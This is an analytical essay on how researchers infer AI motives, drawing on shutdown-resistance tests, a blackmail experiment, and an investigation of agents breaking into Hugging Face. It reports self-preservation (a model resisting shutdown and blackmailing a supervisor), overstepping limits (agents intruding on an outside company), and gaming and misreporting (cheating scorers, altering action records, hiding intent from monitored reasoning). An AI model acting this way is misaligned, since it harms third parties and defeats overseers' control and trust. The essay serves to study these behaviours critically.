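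If the goal comes from the prompt, people can also use the prompt to limit it, for example by telling the model that allowing itself to be shut down takes priority over everything else. Such an instruction might not work if the model had a goal of its own that carried over from one conversation to the next.

The two sides would make different predictions about whether a general instruction to obey the user's intentions would stop the resistance. One participant expects that it wouldn't unless it also mentioned shutdown. If so, developers would have to foresee each kind of bad behaviour and forbid it separately. The defender replies that the model may not know what the user intends in such a strange situation. Both teams' clearer instructions mentioned shutdown explicitly, so their results don't settle this.

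Another experiment is harder to explain by a goal the model took from its task. Anthropic gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes Anthropic's further finding that most models it tested resorted to blackmail even without an explicit goal and when their replacement would share their goals. These models had no unfinished task to protect, so a wish to survive predicts their blackmail better than it predicted the results of the quiz.

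Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others reasoned badly about what the company needed or doubted that the replacement had the same goals. A model with that doubt might resist for the company's sake. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give the model a way to check the replacement's goals, then see whether the blackmail stopped.

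### Lessons from apes that used signs

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers have misread this kind of behaviour before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her teachers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new phrases. But they hadn't counted how often apes produced meaningless combinations, so they couldn't tell whether the phrase was a lucky accident.

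The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs that repeated a request for an orange, with no grammar. The record fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim had learned to keep signing until somebody gave him what he wanted. Nim had a goal under both explanations, but the claim that he was using language wrongly implied that he could also use the signs to say other things.

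Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers don't want, has repeated these mistakes. They say that many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't define what would count as evidence, and describe the results in terms of intentions the evidence doesn't establish. They accept, for example, that o3 cheated when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against Stockfish. But the chess study also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, when they may just be bad moves.

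Summerfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of shutdown tests. If researchers tell a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, its instructions conflict. When it wavers, the researchers report that it tried to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a harmless conflict instead, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If models waver just as often over desserts, we would have no reason to think shutdown is especially important to them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't run this comparison, but when they removed the conflict by moving the shutdown to the end of the quiz, the resistance disappeared.

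The criticism also applies to the blackmail experiment, whose designers acknowledged that their scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster, since we learn little from the role about how the actor behaves off stage. The comparison works better for a short fictional scenario than for an agent with real tools, because an agent playing a role can still delete real files.

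Some people argue that we needn't settle a model's intentions before taking its behaviour seriously, because an operator who can't stop a machine has a problem whatever the cause. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that their results point to a risk of accidents, in which the instructions don't cover a situation and the model causes harm that neither it nor the user intended. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model's ability to do harm is a risk by itself, but say that a model that also tends to pursue harmful goals is a risk "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

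Both points are reasonable because they concern different questions. Knowing how often a model fails to stop may be enough to decide whether to give it control of important equipment, but we need to know why it fails if we want to fix the problem or predict what the model will do elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues also resist the idea that a possible catastrophe justifies accepting weaker evidence of scheming, since exaggerated claims could make people distrust the whole field.

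### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

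OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Each agent had to extract a hidden answer from a piece of software by exploiting a specific weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received one of these.

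Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information that would help them fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal the answers. Agents had already found and shared a general way to work out the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got an answer and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness.

They were mistaken. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the answer. If the agents had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to go on once they had them. The false belief explains why agents that wanted to pass kept working. As with KataGo, we can check independently that the agents held this belief, because they mentioned it repeatedly in what they wrote to themselves and to one another.

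To study the agents' motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive that the AI analysts found | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared resources or access | 66 |
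| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the software they were attacking reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures don't separate the first two motives well, since at least 86 of the agents must have had both. When the analysts had to name one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might read another agent's attempt in order to see how the scorer had treated it. So the strongest reason to doubt that the agents mainly wanted answers is that they already had a way to get them.

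Unclear instructions explain the break-in less well than they explained the resistance in the quiz. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended weakness, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative. So a few agents limited what they would do to pass, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

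The agents may also have been trying to deceive people. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Wherever the investigators found a written reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. Their searches found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from humans, though they may have missed clearer cases. We don't have to suppose that these agents were trying to escape human control to predict that they would alter any record they thought the scorer would read, including one that people rely on.

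### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts, to gather information that only other agents could use. In some of these experiments, the information would arrive only after the agent's own run had ended. The assumption that each agent wants to pass its own test doesn't predict this behavior.

The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers had almost run out of their budget or believed that they had already disqualified themselves. One that agreed under pressure from others still had a very large budget, but described its prospects as "maybe already near zero". An agent in a hopeless position has little to lose by helping, but a goal of passing its own test still gives it no reason to help. Other agents did put their own result first. The agent that proposed one of these experiments cancelled its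 own attempt because it judged the information wasn't worth the risk.

The agents may have cooperated because they wanted one another to succeed. Some described their actions as altruistic, and Wijk and colleagues saw very little explicit trading of favours and no obvious attempts to benefit from the group without contributing. Another possible explanation is that the agents treated each other's messages as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, and one volunteer wrote that it should "obey collective". The agents may also have copied the cooperative behaviour in the messages they read, much as newer models continued GPT-4o mini's drift when they took over its investment fund.

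The order of events is slight evidence that the agents wanted to help rather than to obey. A first group of agents tried one of the risky experiments soon after another agent proposed it, before a coordinating agent began recruiting volunteers. But agents may also treat a proposal as an instruction when it appears on a message board full of requests. It would be stronger evidence of a wish to help if agents took such risks when nobody had suggested it.

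### How far to trust written reasoning

Much of the evidence for these motives comes from what the agents wrote before they acted. The investigators had about 1,300 records with the agents' original reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand.

The investigators warn that these analysts made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The results may therefore make the agents look more innocent or better coordinated than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied. They couldn't question the research model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

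Even if the analysts had summarised everything correctly, the reasoning might not show what caused the agents' actions. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time. In other experiments, researchers monitored models' reasoning for signs of cheating, and the models seemed to learn to leave their intentions out of it. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, which should make the agents less likely to have learned this. A model can also write down a goal that it has only picked up from its training text, as Claude did when it named paperclips.

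So the agents' reasoning is better evidence for some conclusions than for others. Their belief in a strict scorer appears in their messages as well as their reasoning, and it explains a lot of work that would otherwise have been pointless. Their remarks about altruism are harder to interpret. An agent that had just read hundreds of messages about helping the group might use the same words whether it cared about the others or was doing as they asked.

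### Changing one condition at a time

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also began with written reasoning, which suggested uncertainty about which instruction took priority. They tested this by telling Gemini which one did, and its behaviour changed. The Hugging Face investigation included no such test, so its account of the agents' goals remains a well-supported hypothesis.

An experimenter could test whether the agents only want to pass by running them in a sealed copy of the environment and telling half of them, truthfully, that the scorer looks only at the answer. Agents that want to pass should then submit the answer and stop. If they keep investigating the scorer or working on the group's projects, they must be after something else as well. To find out why they help, the experimenter could change only whether another agent asks, keeping what an agent gives up by helping the same. If they help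 only when asked, obedience is the better explanation.

Each experiment should change only a condition to which the agents would respond differently depending on which of the rival goals they have. If the experimenter also gave the agents easier tasks, they might stop cheating because they could pass honestly, and we would learn little about the scorer. The agents also have to believe what the experimenter tells them. Gemini sometimes thought the shutdown was part of the puzzle, and an agent that suspects a trick may keep looking for a hidden scorer even after the experimenter truthfully says there isn't one.
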